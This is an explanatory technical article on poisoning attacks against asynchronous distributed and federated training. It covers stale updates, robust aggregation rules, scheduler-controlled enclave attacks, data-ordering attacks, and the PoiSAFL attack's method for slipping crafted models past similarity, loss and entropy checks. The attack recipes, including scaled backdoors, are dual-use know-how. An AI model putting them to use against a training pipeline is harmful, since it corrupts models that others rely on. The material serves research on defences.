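# Poisoning through stale updates in asynchronous distributed training

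## What is a stale update, and why is it hard to tell from a malicious one?

Poisoning through stale updates is a family of attacks on machine-learning models that many computers train together. Each computer sends corrections, called updates, to a central server, which in asynchronous training applies each one as soon as it arrives. An update is stale if other updates have changed the model since the sender began computing it. A stale update can push the model in the wrong direction even if its sender did everything right, so a server that tolerates such updates will also accept some that attackers made harmful on purpose.

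### Training with a server and many workers

A model is a long list of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, which measures how badly the model does on its data. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent takes a step the opposite way, recomputes the gradient and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step. A gradient over the whole dataset takes a lot of computation, so most training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from one example or a small random batch.

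Large models and datasets outgrow a single machine. *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (Bouhata, Moumen and colleagues, 2022) explains one standard remedy, which is to give several machines, called workers, a full copy of the model and a share of the data each. A central server holds the official copy of the model. Each worker downloads it, computes an update on its own data and sends the update back. The update may be a gradient or the change in the model after some local training. In federated learning, the workers are phones or similar devices, usually called clients, and the data never leave them, so the server has nothing to check the updates against.

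In each round of synchronous training, the server sends every machine the same model, waits for all the updates, averages them and takes one step. Every round therefore has to wait for the slowest machine (the straggler). *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen et al., 2021) measured this delay at Meta, where a population of about 100 million phones was training a language model. Training time per phone spanned more than two orders of magnitude, and a synchronous round of 1,000 phones lasted on average 21 times as long as the mean phone needed. Doubling the number of phones training at once from 1,300 to 2,600 cut the total time by only 17% and raised communication by 73%.

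A common fix is to invite more phones than the round needs and discard the slowest replies. The drawback of this over-selection is that slow phones tend to have a lot of data. When Huba and colleagues used it, the model's perplexity (how badly it predicts text) rose by 53% for clients in the 99th percentile.

Asynchronous SGD drops the waiting altogether. When a worker's gradient arrives, the server applies it and sends that worker the new model, while all the others carry on with whatever copy they have. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *AFLGuard*, write the step in essentially this form:

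x(t+1) = x(t) − γ·g(t−τ)

Here x(t) is the model after the server has changed it t times, γ is the learning rate, and g(t−τ) is the gradient that the worker computed on the older model x(t−τ). The number τ is the staleness of the update: how many times the server has changed the model since the worker read its copy. It counts changes and not seconds, so an update that took an hour has staleness zero if nothing else arrived in that hour. (Some papers count one more than this, so that a perfectly fresh gradient has a delay of 1.)

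In asynchronous training, updates are normally stale. If n workers are equally fast, the other n − 1 each deliver one update while a given worker is computing, so its update has a staleness of n − 1. Real machines vary in speed. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a run with 40 workers sharing 20 processor cores in which the average delay was about 40 server steps and some delays were far longer.

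Buffered training falls between synchronous and fully asynchronous training. *Federated Learning with Buffered Asynchronous Aggregation* (Nguyen, Rabbat and colleagues, 2021) introduced its best-known version, FedBuff, which Papaya runs in production. Clients can join and leave at any time, but the server waits until K updates have accumulated, then applies their average to the model. *Mitigating Participation Imbalance Bias in Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) treats plain asynchronous SGD as the special case K = 1. Buffering reduces staleness because the model changes less often. If at most 100 other updates can arrive while a client trains, a buffer of 10 caps that client's staleness at 10. FedBuff also gives stale updates less weight by multiplying each update by 1/√(1+τ), so one with staleness τ = 3 counts half as much as a fresh update, and one with τ = 99 counts a tenth as much.

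The speed-ups are large enough to explain why companies tolerate staleness. Nguyen and colleagues counted client trips, each consisting of one download, one round of local training and one upload. With K = 10, FedBuff reached its target accuracy with up to 3.3 times fewer trips than the best synchronous method and up to 2.5 times fewer than a fully asynchronous one. When FedBuff and the synchronous method both combined 1,000 updates per step, the synchronous method took 3.6 times as long in simulated clock time on one dataset and 4.06 times as long on another. With over-selection, it took only 1.25 to 1.41 times as long, so much of FedBuff's clock-time advantage comes from not waiting for the slowest clients. In production, Huba and colleagues found asynchronous training almost five times faster than synchronous training.

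### What a malicious worker may do and know

The literature takes its model of misbehaviour from distributed computing. A Byzantine worker may send anything at any time, and may collude with others. The cause can be a hardware fault, a software bug, corrupt data or an attacker. The model does not distinguish between these, because a defence that works against the worst behaviour also works against the rest. *Asynchronous Byzantine Machine Learning (the case of SGD)* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard setup, in which at most f of the n workers are Byzantine and the server is given f but not the identities of those workers. The server is assumed to be honest.

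Fang and colleagues divide poisoning attacks into untargeted and targeted ones. An untargeted attack makes the model perform badly on all inputs. A targeted attack changes the model's answers only on inputs the attacker chooses. The usual example is a backdoor, in which the malicious client copies some of its training images, adds a small patch to the corner of each copy, and gives the copies a false label. It then trains on the originals and the copies, and scales up the resulting update before sending it. The finished model gives the false label to any image with the patch but behaves normally otherwise, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the damage.

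The attacker may create the malicious clients as fake accounts or break into real ones. An attacker with partial knowledge sees only the data and updates of the clients it controls. One with full knowledge also sees every other client's data and updates, and knows the server's defence and its settings. That is probably unrealistic for a network of phones, but it is the right assumption for testing a defence. Full knowledge lets an attacker keep crafted updates within the natural spread of honest ones, and staleness widens that spread.

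### Why robust averaging needs a crowd

Synchronous training has well-developed defenses against Byzantine workers, which start from the fact that plain averaging offers no protection. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that a single Byzantine worker can make any fixed weighted sum of the workers' updates equal any value it chooses. For example, if nine honest workers each send +1 and the attacker wants an average of −5, it sends −59, because (9 − 59)/10 = −5. FedBuff is vulnerable to the same attack because its server averages the updates in its buffer.

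Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a minority of workers cannot move far. Krum, proposed by Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and applies the update with the lowest score. Its guarantee requires n > 2f + 2. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the workers' values for each parameter separately. The trimmed mean discards a fixed fraction of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) showed that when distributed training uses the median or the trimmed mean, the error that Byzantine machines cause stays bounded under their assumptions and grows with the share of machines that are Byzantine. In the example with ten workers, all three rules return +1, so the −59 has no effect.

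These rules rely on two features that asynchronous training lacks. In a synchronous round, every honest worker computes its update on the same model, so the honest updates cluster. Each worker also contributes exactly one update, so a minority of workers contributes a minority of the updates.

Median and Krum filter out bad updates by comparing updates with each other, so they don't work when updates arrive one at a time. The median of a single number is that number, and a single update has no neighbours for Krum to measure. Taking the median of the last ten updates doesn't reliably solve this, because all ten may have come from the same Byzantine worker, as Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) point out in *Zeno++*. A Byzantine worker can supply a majority of updates just by reporting faster than the others. If one worker in ten is Byzantine and reports ten times as often as each of the other nine,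 it supplies 10 of every 19 updates. This is why Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, prefer to count the Byzantine share of updates rather than of workers.

Accepting only one update per worker does not easily solve the problem, because the server would need to know who sent each update, and Xie and colleagues assume that a Byzantine worker can forge its identity. In a synchronous round, the server can discard duplicates because each worker should report only once, but in asynchronous training a fast honest worker normally reports repeatedly. Even with reliable identities, ten updates from ten workers would be based on ten different versions of the model, so the honest ones would differ for reasons unrelated to an attack.

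### A worked example in one dimension

A model with a single parameter x shows how far that disagreement can go. Its loss is x²/2, so the gradient at any point is x and the best model is x = 0. The model starts at x = 1, the learning rate is 0.6, and three honest workers (A, B and C) all read x = 1. Each computes the correct gradient at that point, +1, and they report one after another.

| Update from | Staleness | Model before | True gradient there | Gradient sent | Model after | Loss after |
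|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| B | 1 | 0.4 | +0.4 | +1 | −0.2 | 0.02 |
| C | 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | +1 | −0.8 | 0.32 |

B's update was stale but still useful, because it lowered the loss even though it overshot the minimum. By the time C's update was applied, the model had already passed zero and the true gradient had changed sign, so the update pushed the model the wrong way and multiplied the loss by 16. C had computed its gradient correctly, but for an earlier version of the model.

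Suppose an attacker in C's place has just read the current model, x = −0.2. The attacker computes the true gradient, −0.2, multiplies it by −5 and sends the result, +1. The server receives the same number in both cases, at the same moment and with the same current model, so no test that looks only at the update and the current model can accept one and reject the other.

Dampening stale updates does not distinguish them from malicious ones either. With FedBuff's weight for staleness 2, about 0.58, the model ends up near −0.55 and the loss is still about 0.15, more than seven times what it was before C reported. The weight depends only on an update's age, so an attacker's update that is as old as C's is scaled down by the same factor, and an update from an attacker that has just read the model is not scaled down at all.

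The example is deliberately harsh. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first two updates would have taken the model from 1 to 0.9 and then 0.8, and C's +1 would have been 25% too large and otherwise fine. What matters is how far the model has travelled since the worker read it, and how quickly the gradient changes along the way. The Lipschitz coefficient, written L, puts a ceiling on that change:

size of (stale gradient − current gradient) ≤ L × size of (current model − old model)

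In the example, L is 1, the model had moved by 1.2, and the two gradients (+1 and −0.2) differ by exactly 1.2. Damaskinos and colleagues conclude that the greater the curvature of the loss, the fewer steps apart two gradients can be and still be meaningfully compared.

The server has to accept a range of updates around what it expects, and the range must be wide enough to let most honest stale ones through. An attacker can send any update within that range. The attacker's update doesn't need to match an honest stale gradient exactly, which would hardly ever happen across the millions of parameters in a real model.

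### What the server would have to know

The difficulty does not depend on staleness alone. Otsuka and colleagues prove that no rule which processes updates one at a time, with nothing else to go on, can match the usual standard of robustness. Suppose the server passes each update through some function h and averages the results over n workers. The standard allows an error in proportion to how much the honest workers disagree, so if they agree perfectly the error must be zero. Let n − 1 honest workers all send a, and let one attacker send y. Then

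((n − 1)/n)·h(a) + (1/n)·h(y) = a

has to hold for every a and every y. Setting y = a gives h(a) = a, so h must leave every update as it is. But then the left side is the plain average, which equals a only when y = a. No such function exists.

The proof is short because the standard is strict: it insists on a perfect answer when honest workers are unanimous. A server that merely capped the length of every update would fail it, and yet the cap would limit what any single update could do. It would not limit a worker that sends a thousand of them. (Whether any protection is possible once delays have no bound is a separate question, with an impossibility theorem of its own.)

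The server needs a reference to compare an update with, and the published defences have used three kinds. The first is the worker's own history. Kardam, the method of Damaskinos and colleagues, compares the change in a worker's gradient with the change in the model between that worker's reports. This assumes that workers cannot swap identities.

Another option is for the server to compute its own update on a small trusted dataset and compare incoming updates with it, as Zeno++ and AFLGuard do. In the example, the server's update would be close to −0.2, so an update of +1 would be easy to spot. *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2020) objects that in federated learning, keeping any data on the server creates a privacy risk and sometimes a legal one.

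Yang and Li instead use the other workers' updates, which the server collects in several buffers and combines with a median or trimmed mean once every buffer holds at least one. Dahan and Levy keep the latest contribution from every worker and weight it by how often that worker has reported. Both methods give the server a group of updates to compare, somewhat as in a synchronous round, but they have to handle updates that were computed from different versions of the model.

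None of this information reveals intent. A check against a trusted dataset would flag C's +1 as harmful whether or not C was honest, and for that one step rejecting it is the better choice. But the harm from rejecting honest updates builds up over many steps. Every defence has a false positive rate, the share of honest updates it rejects, and if those rejections fall mostly on slow workers, the model stops learning from their data. At Meta, the slow phones were often the ones with the most examples.

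## Can an attacker poison a model by controlling only the timing of updates?

An attacker can poison a model this way in at least one setting. In *Game of Threads*, Sanchez Vicarte, Schreiber and colleagues (2020) ruined a trained image classifier using only updates that the user's own code computed from the user's own data. The attacker controlled only when each part of the program ran.

### Why an enclave leaves timing exposed

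Someone who wants to train a model on private data may rent a cloud machine without trusting its owner. Enclaves, such as those provided by Intel's SGX, are meant for this case. An enclave is a region of memory that the processor protects so that no other software, including the operating system, can read or alter its contents. The hardware also lets the user verify that the enclave started with the expected code and data. Ordinary poisoning fails here because the machine's owner cannot swap the images, edit a gradient or overwrite the model.

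The operating system still decides when each thread runs, where threads are parts of a program that run side by side. Chen, Lin and Zhang (2023) explain in *Controlled Data Races in Enclaves* that enclaves leave thread management outside to keep the amount of trusted code small. A hostile operating system can pause an enclave thread after any single instruction. In a study that was not about machine learning, they searched four SGX development kits and eight open-source projects and found 1,780 data races, places where the result can depend on which thread reaches a piece of memory first. Such bugs normally occur at random, but an attacker who controls the threads can trigger them at will.

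Asynchronous training allows race conditions by design. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues attacked a PyTorch example of Hogwild, a method in which threads act as workers, share one copy of the model in memory and update it without waiting for each other. Hogwild works because threads normally run at similar speeds, so most gradients are computed from a recent version of the model. The operating system can make the threads run at very different speeds, even if the code has no bugs.

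### An update with an old learning rate

The simplest variant exploits the learning rate. Training usually starts with large steps and ends with small ones. In these experiments the learning rate began at 0.1, then dropped to 0.01 at epoch 150 (an epoch is one pass over the training data) and to 0.001 at epoch 250. Each Hogwild thread keeps its own learning rate. If the operating system pauses a thread early in training and resumes it at the end, that thread still uses 0.1 while the others use 0.001, so its steps are 100 times too large. A gradient of 2 changes a parameter by 0.2 instead of 0.002. The step may well point in the right direction, but it carries the model far past the minimum.

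The first section's definition of staleness does not capture this. A thread that reads the model only after it wakes applies an old learning rate to a fresh gradient. Because τ is close to zero, FedBuff's dampening would leave the gradient at nearly full weight.

The target was ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 validation images in ten equally common classes. Before the attack, the network classified more than 90% of the validation images correctly. Each oversized update lowered this accuracy, and several in a row could reduce it to about 10%, the level of an untrained network. ResNet-18 usually needed more than one such update to fall that far, and LeNet-5, a smaller network, needed fewer than ResNet-18.

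The damage lasts only if training ends soon afterwards, because further updates from the honest threads usually repair the model. The attacker therefore has to make the bad updates the last ones.

### Pushing the model towards one label

In the second variant, the attacker again uses an old learning rate but also selects which minibatch the update comes from. A minibatch is the small random sample of images used to compute each gradient. On average, a tenth of the images in a CIFAR-10 minibatch belong to any given class, but by chance some minibatches contain many more. With 64 images per minibatch, Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues expected one or two minibatches in 200 epochs to have at least 30% of their images from a chosen class, and about six to have at least 28%. The attacker waits for one of these and pauses the thread that drew it.

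A lopsided minibatch biases the model because of how classifiers learn. The network gives each label a score and converts the scores into probabilities. For one image, the gradient on a label's score is p − 1 if that label is correct and p if it is not, where p is the probability the network gave it. The average over a minibatch is therefore

gradient on label j's score = (average probability given to j) − (share of images labelled j)

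Training subtracts the gradient, so the score for j rises whenever the minibatch contains more of j than the network predicts. In a well-trained network the two terms almost cancel, but a learning rate 100 times too large amplifies the remaining difference enough to matter.

The attacker needs to know which labels a thread has drawn. The PyTorch example used a fixed random seed, so anyone could work out every minibatch in advance. If the seed is secret, the attacker can still use the operating system to observe which memory pages the thread reads. This reveals the labels if the attacker knows which images belong to which class, as with a public dataset.

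The table shows how often the attacked model predicted the attacker's label, for three choices of label and averaged over ten runs. The normal rate is about 10%.

| Images per minibatch | Share with the chosen label | Paused threads | Label 1 | Label 3 | Label 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 40% | 1 | 23.1% | 37.3% | 36.4% |
| 64 | 30% | 2 | 32.9% | 26.4% | 36.6% |
| 128 | 20% | 4 | 11.1% | 16.7% | 17.3% |

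The headline result of "up to about 40%" corresponds to the 37.3% here. Larger minibatches are rarely as lopsided, and with 128 images the attack on label 1 had almost no effect. More bias did not always strengthen the attack. Above 50% the results became erratic, possibly because such minibatches never occur in normal training.

This is also much easier to notice than a backdoor. Only 10% of the validation images carry the chosen label, so a model that predicts it 37.3% of the time must get at least 27.3% of all images wrong. Its accuracy falls from over 90% to at most 72.7%, and a user who tests the returned model on held-out images would see the drop.

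### Stale gradients that add up

In the third variant, which does not need an old learning rate, the operating system makes many threads read the same version of the model and then lets them apply their gradients one after another. With N threads, the last update has a staleness of N − 1. This causes the same overshooting as in the first section's one-dimensional example, on a larger scale.

Delaying updates does not poison a model at the end of training if the minibatches are ordinary. Near a minimum, gradients from random samples point in different directions and mostly cancel, and Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues found that even large numbers of stale updates left accuracy about the same. They therefore combined staleness with minibatches that contained too many images of one class. When every thread's minibatch is skewed toward the same class, the gradients point in similar directions and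 their small steps add up to a large one.

The attack needs fewer threads when more of each minibatch has the chosen label. The tests used up to 1,000 threads when the share was 20% or 30%, but only up to 50 when it was 100%. Minibatches of 32 images that all share one label essentially never occur by chance, while about 1,000 minibatches with at least 28% of their images from one label should occur under the settings tested. The attacker can't use more threads than the user started, so the realistic form of this attack requires a run with unusually many threads.

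### How much of the attack did the experiments carry out?

The published results come from two separate tests. One ran inside a real SGX enclave and showed that the operating system could recognise a lopsided minibatch, hold back the thread that drew it, and release that thread after the others had finished. The test program loaded the images and drew minibatches but did not compute gradients or train a network, because no complete asynchronous training system for SGX was publicly available.

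The accuracy figures come from PyTorch, outside any enclave. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to convergence, saved it, and had attack threads apply the harmful updates directly to the saved copy. This shortcut is reasonable because an update does the same damage however the attacker delayed it. The researchers also released code in which the operating system manages the first two variants during training. Those two variants depend on a falling learning rate. This is standard practice, but they had to add it to the PyTorch example, which would otherwise have resisted both variants.

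### What a hostile scheduler can do in theory

Two years earlier, *The Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Asynchronous Shared Memory* (Alistarh, De Sa and Konstantinov, 2018) had studied how much a hostile scheduler can slow training. The scheduler has access to the algorithm and every random choice, and it decides which thread takes the next step. Its power is limited by τmax, the largest number of iterations that can overlap with any one iteration.

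Their main example has two threads and, once again, the loss x²/2. Ignore the noise, start at x = 1 and use a learning rate α of 0.1. Both threads compute the gradient at the start, which is +1. The scheduler holds the second thread back while the first takes τ steps, each of which multiplies x by 0.9. Then it releases the second thread, whose old gradient subtracts 0.1. The model ends up at

x = (1 − α)^τ − α

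After 100 steps the first thread has brought x down to about 0.00003, and the stale gradient then moves it to almost exactly −0.1. A single thread working alone would get within 0.1 of zero in 22 steps. If the scheduler waits 1,000 steps instead, x still ends up at −0.1 after 1,001 steps, so a longer delay makes one stale gradient undo more steps of progress.

Alistarh and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. With a fixed learning rate, a scheduler that can impose long enough delays can slow convergence by a factor proportional to the delay. In the example, a delay τ is long enough when 2(1 − α)^τ ≤ α, which takes 29 steps with a learning rate α of 0.1 and 528 with a rate of 0.01. The smaller rate also shrinks the error left by the stale gradient from 0.1 to 0.01, but it makes ordinary training about ten times slower.

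Alistarh and colleagues also proved a more encouraging upper bound. If the user picks a learning rate small enough for the expected delays, the slowdown grows only with √(τmax·n), where n is the number of threads. For 8 threads and a τmax of 800, that is 80 instead of 800, ignoring constants. The growth is slower because, with only n threads, very few iterations can be extremely late at the same time. The two bounds are compatible because the lower bound assumes the scheduler chooses its delay after the user has fixed the learning rate, while the upper bound assumes the user chooses the learning rate with the maximum delay in mind.

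The upper bound is hard to apply to neural networks. It assumes a strongly convex loss, roughly a bowl with one minimum, which neural networks do not have. The safe learning rate also shrinks as the square root of the number of parameters grows, so it could be impractically small for a model with millions of parameters.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe this earlier work as a study of denial of service, since it concerns how long training takes and not how good the final model is. But a stale gradient can also harm the final model. In the example, a user who stops training just after the stale gradient arrives gets x = −0.1, even though the model was practically perfect one step earlier. Alistarh and colleagues noticed that a late thread could push the model back out of the region around the minimum. To prevent this, they changed the algorithm to halve the learning rate from one stage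 of training to the next and apply an update only in the stage that produced it.

### Defences and what they cost

That rule would also stop the first two attack variants in *Game of Threads*, because a thread from an early stage could no longer write to the model at the end. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues similarly recommend making all threads wait for each other at intervals, such as the end of every epoch. This brings back some of the waiting that asynchronous training is meant to avoid, though far less than waiting at every update would. These periodic waits do not stop the third variant, because it needs no long pause.

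Another option is to keep the learning rate on a central server, so that a paused worker cannot keep an old value. Many distributed systems already do this. Chiron, a system for training inside SGX enclaves, leaves the learning rate with the workers to reduce the server's work. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues consider it vulnerable to all three variants, though they did not attack it. A system with several servers may also be vulnerable if each keeps its own learning rate and the attacker can pause one while the others continue.

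A direct limit on staleness helps only against the third variant. One existing method makes a thread start over if others have changed the model more than P times since its last update. This has no effect on an old learning rate, and it catches a group of stale threads only if the group is larger than P. A lower P offers more protection but presumably discards more work from honest threads.

Hiding the minibatches would prevent the attacker from choosing a label. The user could shuffle the whole dataset with a method whose memory accesses reveal nothing, but this takes on the order of n·log²n swaps for n items, which is a huge overhead for a dataset of hundreds of gigabytes. Reading unshuffled data in a random order is not enough, because the operating system can still track which item the thread reads. Even a perfect shuffle would not protect against the first variant, which works with any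 minibatch.

The Byzantine defences from the first section are poorly suited to this attacker. They assume that at most f of n workers misbehave, but this attacker can use the operating system to delay every thread on the machine. Cyclades would remove the race by making asynchronous training deterministic. However, it relies on sparse data, where each example involves only a few parameters, which rules out most neural networks.

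### From threads to data order and networks

Later work has mostly moved to neighbouring forms of control. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, let the attacker decide the order in which a model sees its training data. This works even with a single worker and no stale updates. To see why, take N steps with learning rate η from a starting point x₁:

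final model = x₁ − η·(sum of all N gradients at x₁) + η²·(a term that depends on the order) + smaller terms

The sum is the same in any order, so the order would hardly matter with tiny steps. With realistic steps, the order-dependent η² term is large enough that the attacker can exploit it.

The damage depends on what the attacker can rearrange. Changing only the order of whole minibatches cut ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%, and made almost no difference on a dataset of news articles. Regrouping the images into different minibatches reduced the network to near-random guessing. Shumailov and colleagues also planted a backdoor using clean images whose gradients resembled those of poisoned images. The trigger worked 91% of the time if the attacker could see the model and 68% if not, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoned data. This attack repeats some images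 and leaves out others, so it involves selection as well as order. *Let the Neurons Die* (2026) also considers an attacker who can only reorder correctly labelled data.

An enclave that draws its own random minibatches blocks the direct form of this attack. The second variant in *Game of Threads* gets around this by waiting for a suitable minibatch to come up by chance.

In *Network-Level Adversaries in Federated Learning* (2022), Severi, Jagielski and colleagues studied an attacker who interferes with the network to block selected clients' updates in synchronous training. In a text-classification task, dropping the updates of five clients cut accuracy on one class from 87% to 17%. Because those updates never arrive, the attack works by removing data rather than making it stale. When the server defended against this by inviting useful clients more often, accuracy on that class rose to 96%,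 higher than before the attack.

The closest thing to a timing attack on distributed asynchronous training is a small experiment in *FLINT* (Shuvo, Ashik and Hossain, 2026), which jammed the uplinks of honest clients in a three-device 5G test network. Jamming slowed synchronous training but barely changed its final accuracy. Rounds for one type of network took 243 seconds instead of 44. Under asynchronous training, the server continued without the jammed client, and the model got worse. In one run, the jamming lasted for about seven updates, but the loss kept rising for roughly 15 more before it fell. Final accuracy was 0.626, compared with 0.628 without jamming.

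That run supports the idea that delays can do harm after the attacker has stopped, but the model also recovered, as in *Game of Threads*. Continuous jamming of another network did more damage, but it also kept updates from reaching the model, and Shuvo and colleagues describe those that got through as partial as well as stale. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of timing as pausing a thread does.

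Nobody appears to have demonstrated the scheduling attack itself on several machines or on a GPU cluster, where most large models train. *Game of Threads* demonstrates control over an enclave's threads only on a single desktop CPU, although the PyTorch part of the work can run on a GPU.

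## How do malicious workers hide crafted updates among stale ones?

A malicious worker cannot pause anyone else's machine, as the cloud operator in *Game of Threads* can, but it can choose what it sends and, within limits, when. Researchers designed most published attacks for synchronous training and later carried them over, so these attacks manipulate only what the worker sends and do not exploit delay. PoiSAFL is an exception. Its attacker estimates how far an honest but very stale model strays from the current one, and keeps the malicious models within that distance.

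### The standard test attacks

Experiments on asynchronous defences mostly use the same few attacks. The table describes the versions Fang and colleagues used and the error rate each attack caused under ordinary asynchronous SGD with no defence. Forty clients, eight of them malicious, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, where random guessing gives an error rate of 90%.

| Attack | What a malicious client does | Error rate |
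|---|---|---|
| None | | 26% |
| Label flipping | Trains normally but on wrong labels. With C classes, label y becomes C − 1 − y, so a handwritten 1 becomes an 8 | 40% |
| Gaussian noise | Sends large random numbers with mean zero instead of a gradient | 88% |
| Gradient deviation | Computes its honest gradient and sends it multiplied by −10 | 90% |
| Scaled backdoor | Trains on its own images plus mislabelled copies that carry a trigger, then enlarges the update | 76% |
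| Adaptive | Looks for updates that the defence will accept and that move the model far from its normal course | 90% |

Gradient deviation needs a large factor because honest clients are in the majority. If 80% of the updates equal the true gradient g and 20% equal −g, the average is 0.8g − 0.2g = 0.6g, and training only slows down. With −10g, the average is 0.8g − 2g = −1.2g, so training increases the loss instead of reducing it. Sign flipping, a similar attack that appears in many other papers, reverses the update's sign, with or without enlarging the update.

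The backdoor worked on 99% of the images with the trigger, but it also nearly tripled the error on clean images, which anyone testing the model would have noticed. A scaled backdoor in *SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was far less visible. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image dataset, the trigger worked every time, while the error on clean images rose only from 61% to 62%.

The adaptive attack is the only one in the table tailored to the defence. Fang and colleagues adapted it from a framework for synchronous training, where the attacker tries to shift the server's combined update. AFLGuard applies updates one at a time, so they had to treat it as if it averaged the updates it accepts. AFLGuard largely withstood the attack, but an attack designed for one-at-a-time updates might have been a harder test.

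Three subtler attacks, also from the synchronous literature, are designed to stay within the spread of honest updates. Little Is Enough (LIE) adds a small amount of noise to the average honest update. Min-Max sends an update whose distance from any honest one is no greater than the largest distance between two honest ones, and Min-Sum applies a similar limit to the sum of the squared distances. *AsyncFilter* (Kang and Li, 2024) tested all three against FedBuff with 20 malicious clients out of 100, and the damage depended heavily on the dataset. LIE barely changed accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits (97.0% to 96.9%), but cut it from 83.9% to 52.0% on CIFAR-10. Min-Max did no harm on CIFAR-10 but cut accuracy from 56.0% to 17.3% on CINIC-10, a larger set of similar images.

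In simulations by Fang and colleagues and by Gao and colleagues, every client gets a random delay, by default between 0 and 10 changes to the model, so malicious clients do not choose their own. Gao and colleagues also varied the maximum delay from 5 to 50 and found that several defences got much worse as it rose. Under Gaussian noise, Kardam's error rose sharply once the maximum passed 20 and eventually approached that of random guessing. But raising the maximum also lengthened honest clients' delays, so the experiment does not show what attackers could gain by choosing theirs.

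### How honest disagreement makes room for an attacker

The one-dimensional example from the first section, where the gradient at x is x, shows why staleness helps an attacker who follows the Min-Max rule. Suppose three honest workers have all just read the current model, x = −0.2, so each sends −0.2. Because the honest updates are identical, the attacker can send only −0.2 under the rule.

Now suppose the workers read the model at x = 1, x = 0.4 and x = −0.2. They send +1, +0.4 and −0.2, which differ by up to 1.2. The attacker can send anything from −0.2 to +1 without standing out, including the +1 that drove the model away from its minimum in the first section.

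Kang and Li looked for the same effect in real updates. They had 500 clients train a small network on MNIST, with the server changing the model after every 150 arrivals, and plotted the updates in two dimensions. The updates clustered by staleness, with a separate centre for each level. Uneven data across clients spread the updates out around these centres. Kang and Li report that the differences between model versions were larger than those between poisoned and genuine updates, even when data was evenly distributed. The plots give limited support for this comparison because they were made with t-SNE, which preserves which points are neighbours but distorts longer distances.

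Most defences do not distinguish updates by staleness, and the PoiSAFL attack exploits this. The AsyncFilter defence compares each update only with others of the same staleness.

### PoiSAFL: imitating the stalest honest model

*PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an untargeted attack on a form of buffered training. Clients send whole models instead of gradients, and the server updates its model at regular intervals using whatever has arrived.

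The attacker does not know which defence the server uses, so the malicious models have to pass three kinds of check. Similarity checks reject models that are far from the others or from a reference. Performance checks reject models with a high loss on a trusted dataset. Entropy checks reject models whose predictions are uncertain, on the assumption that a model trained on real data should make fairly confident predictions.

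A server that accepts stale models must tolerate some distance and some extra loss, and the attacker needs to know how much. It can estimate this without seeing any honest client's model. Suppose the slowest clients' models have a staleness of S. The attacker takes a model that one of its own clients trained honestly S rounds ago and treats it as a stand-in for the stalest model the server would accept now. Every malicious model then has to satisfy two conditions:

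loss of malicious model ≤ β × loss of stand-in

distance of malicious model from current model ≤ γ × distance of stand-in from current model

The factor β is at least 1 and loosens the loss limit, because an honest model may do badly for reasons other than staleness. The factor γ is at most 1 and tightens the distance limit, because a round may not include a model as stale as S.

To do damage within these limits, the attacker first trains a model to give wrong answers. It then trains the malicious models partly to imitate this one and partly to give correct answers, until their loss is low enough. Finally, it scales them to meet the distance limit. If the models still fall outside the limits, it repeats the last two stages. The malicious models are trained on real data, so their predictions are confident enough to pass the entropy check. Pang and colleagues call the attack scalable because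 an attacker could add a stage for each new kind of defence. They argue this from the attack's design and tested only the three stages described here.

The attacker can produce malicious models faster than the fastest honest client can train, so its clients report in every round with the lowest possible staleness. A server that dampens stale updates therefore gives their updates full weight. Comparing updates only within the same staleness group, as AsyncFilter does, seems like a natural defense, because it would compare the malicious models with other fresh ones, which vary less. Pang and colleagues did not test AsyncFilter.

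### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the data on its own clients, plenty of computing power, and knowledge of how often every client takes part, which it uses to work out S. It does not need honest clients' data or models. Pang and colleagues consider these assumptions weak, though a phone in a large network would not normally see when other phones report. They also assume the attacker controls at least one of the fastest clients, which is convenient but not necessary, because a client that took part once every S rounds could also supply the stand-in.

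Reporting in every round gives the attacker more influence than its share of clients suggests. The experiments used 60 clients, whose training times ranged evenly from one to six rounds, and 12 of them were malicious. If the remaining 48 are spread evenly over the six speeds, there are eight at each, and the number of honest models that arrive per round is about

8 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6) = 19.6

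The 12 malicious models therefore make up about 38% of each batch, although the attacker controls only 20% of the clients. If the server also weights each model by one over its staleness, the honest models' total weight falls to about 11.9 while the malicious models keep their full weight of 12, which raises the attacker's share to about half.

### How much accuracy PoiSAFL destroys

Pang and colleagues tested the attack on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), GTSRB (traffic signs) and CIFAR-10. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost when the data were evenly distributed. The figure in brackets is the loss from the most damaging of six other attacks, including label flipping, sign flipping, LIE and Min-Sum. Without an attack, accuracy was 89–90% on Fashion-MNIST, 95–96% on GTSRB and 77–78% on CIFAR-10.

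| Defence | What it checks or limits | Fashion-MNIST | GTSRB | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Similarity | 58.8 (7.1) | 23.8 (3.0) | 56.7 (14.8) |
| Trimmed mean | Similarity | 36.2 (11.8) | 16.8 (2.9) | 31.5 (18.1) |
| Norm clipping | Size of the update | 12.7 (2.3) | 23.2 (9.1) | 15.4 (13.7) |
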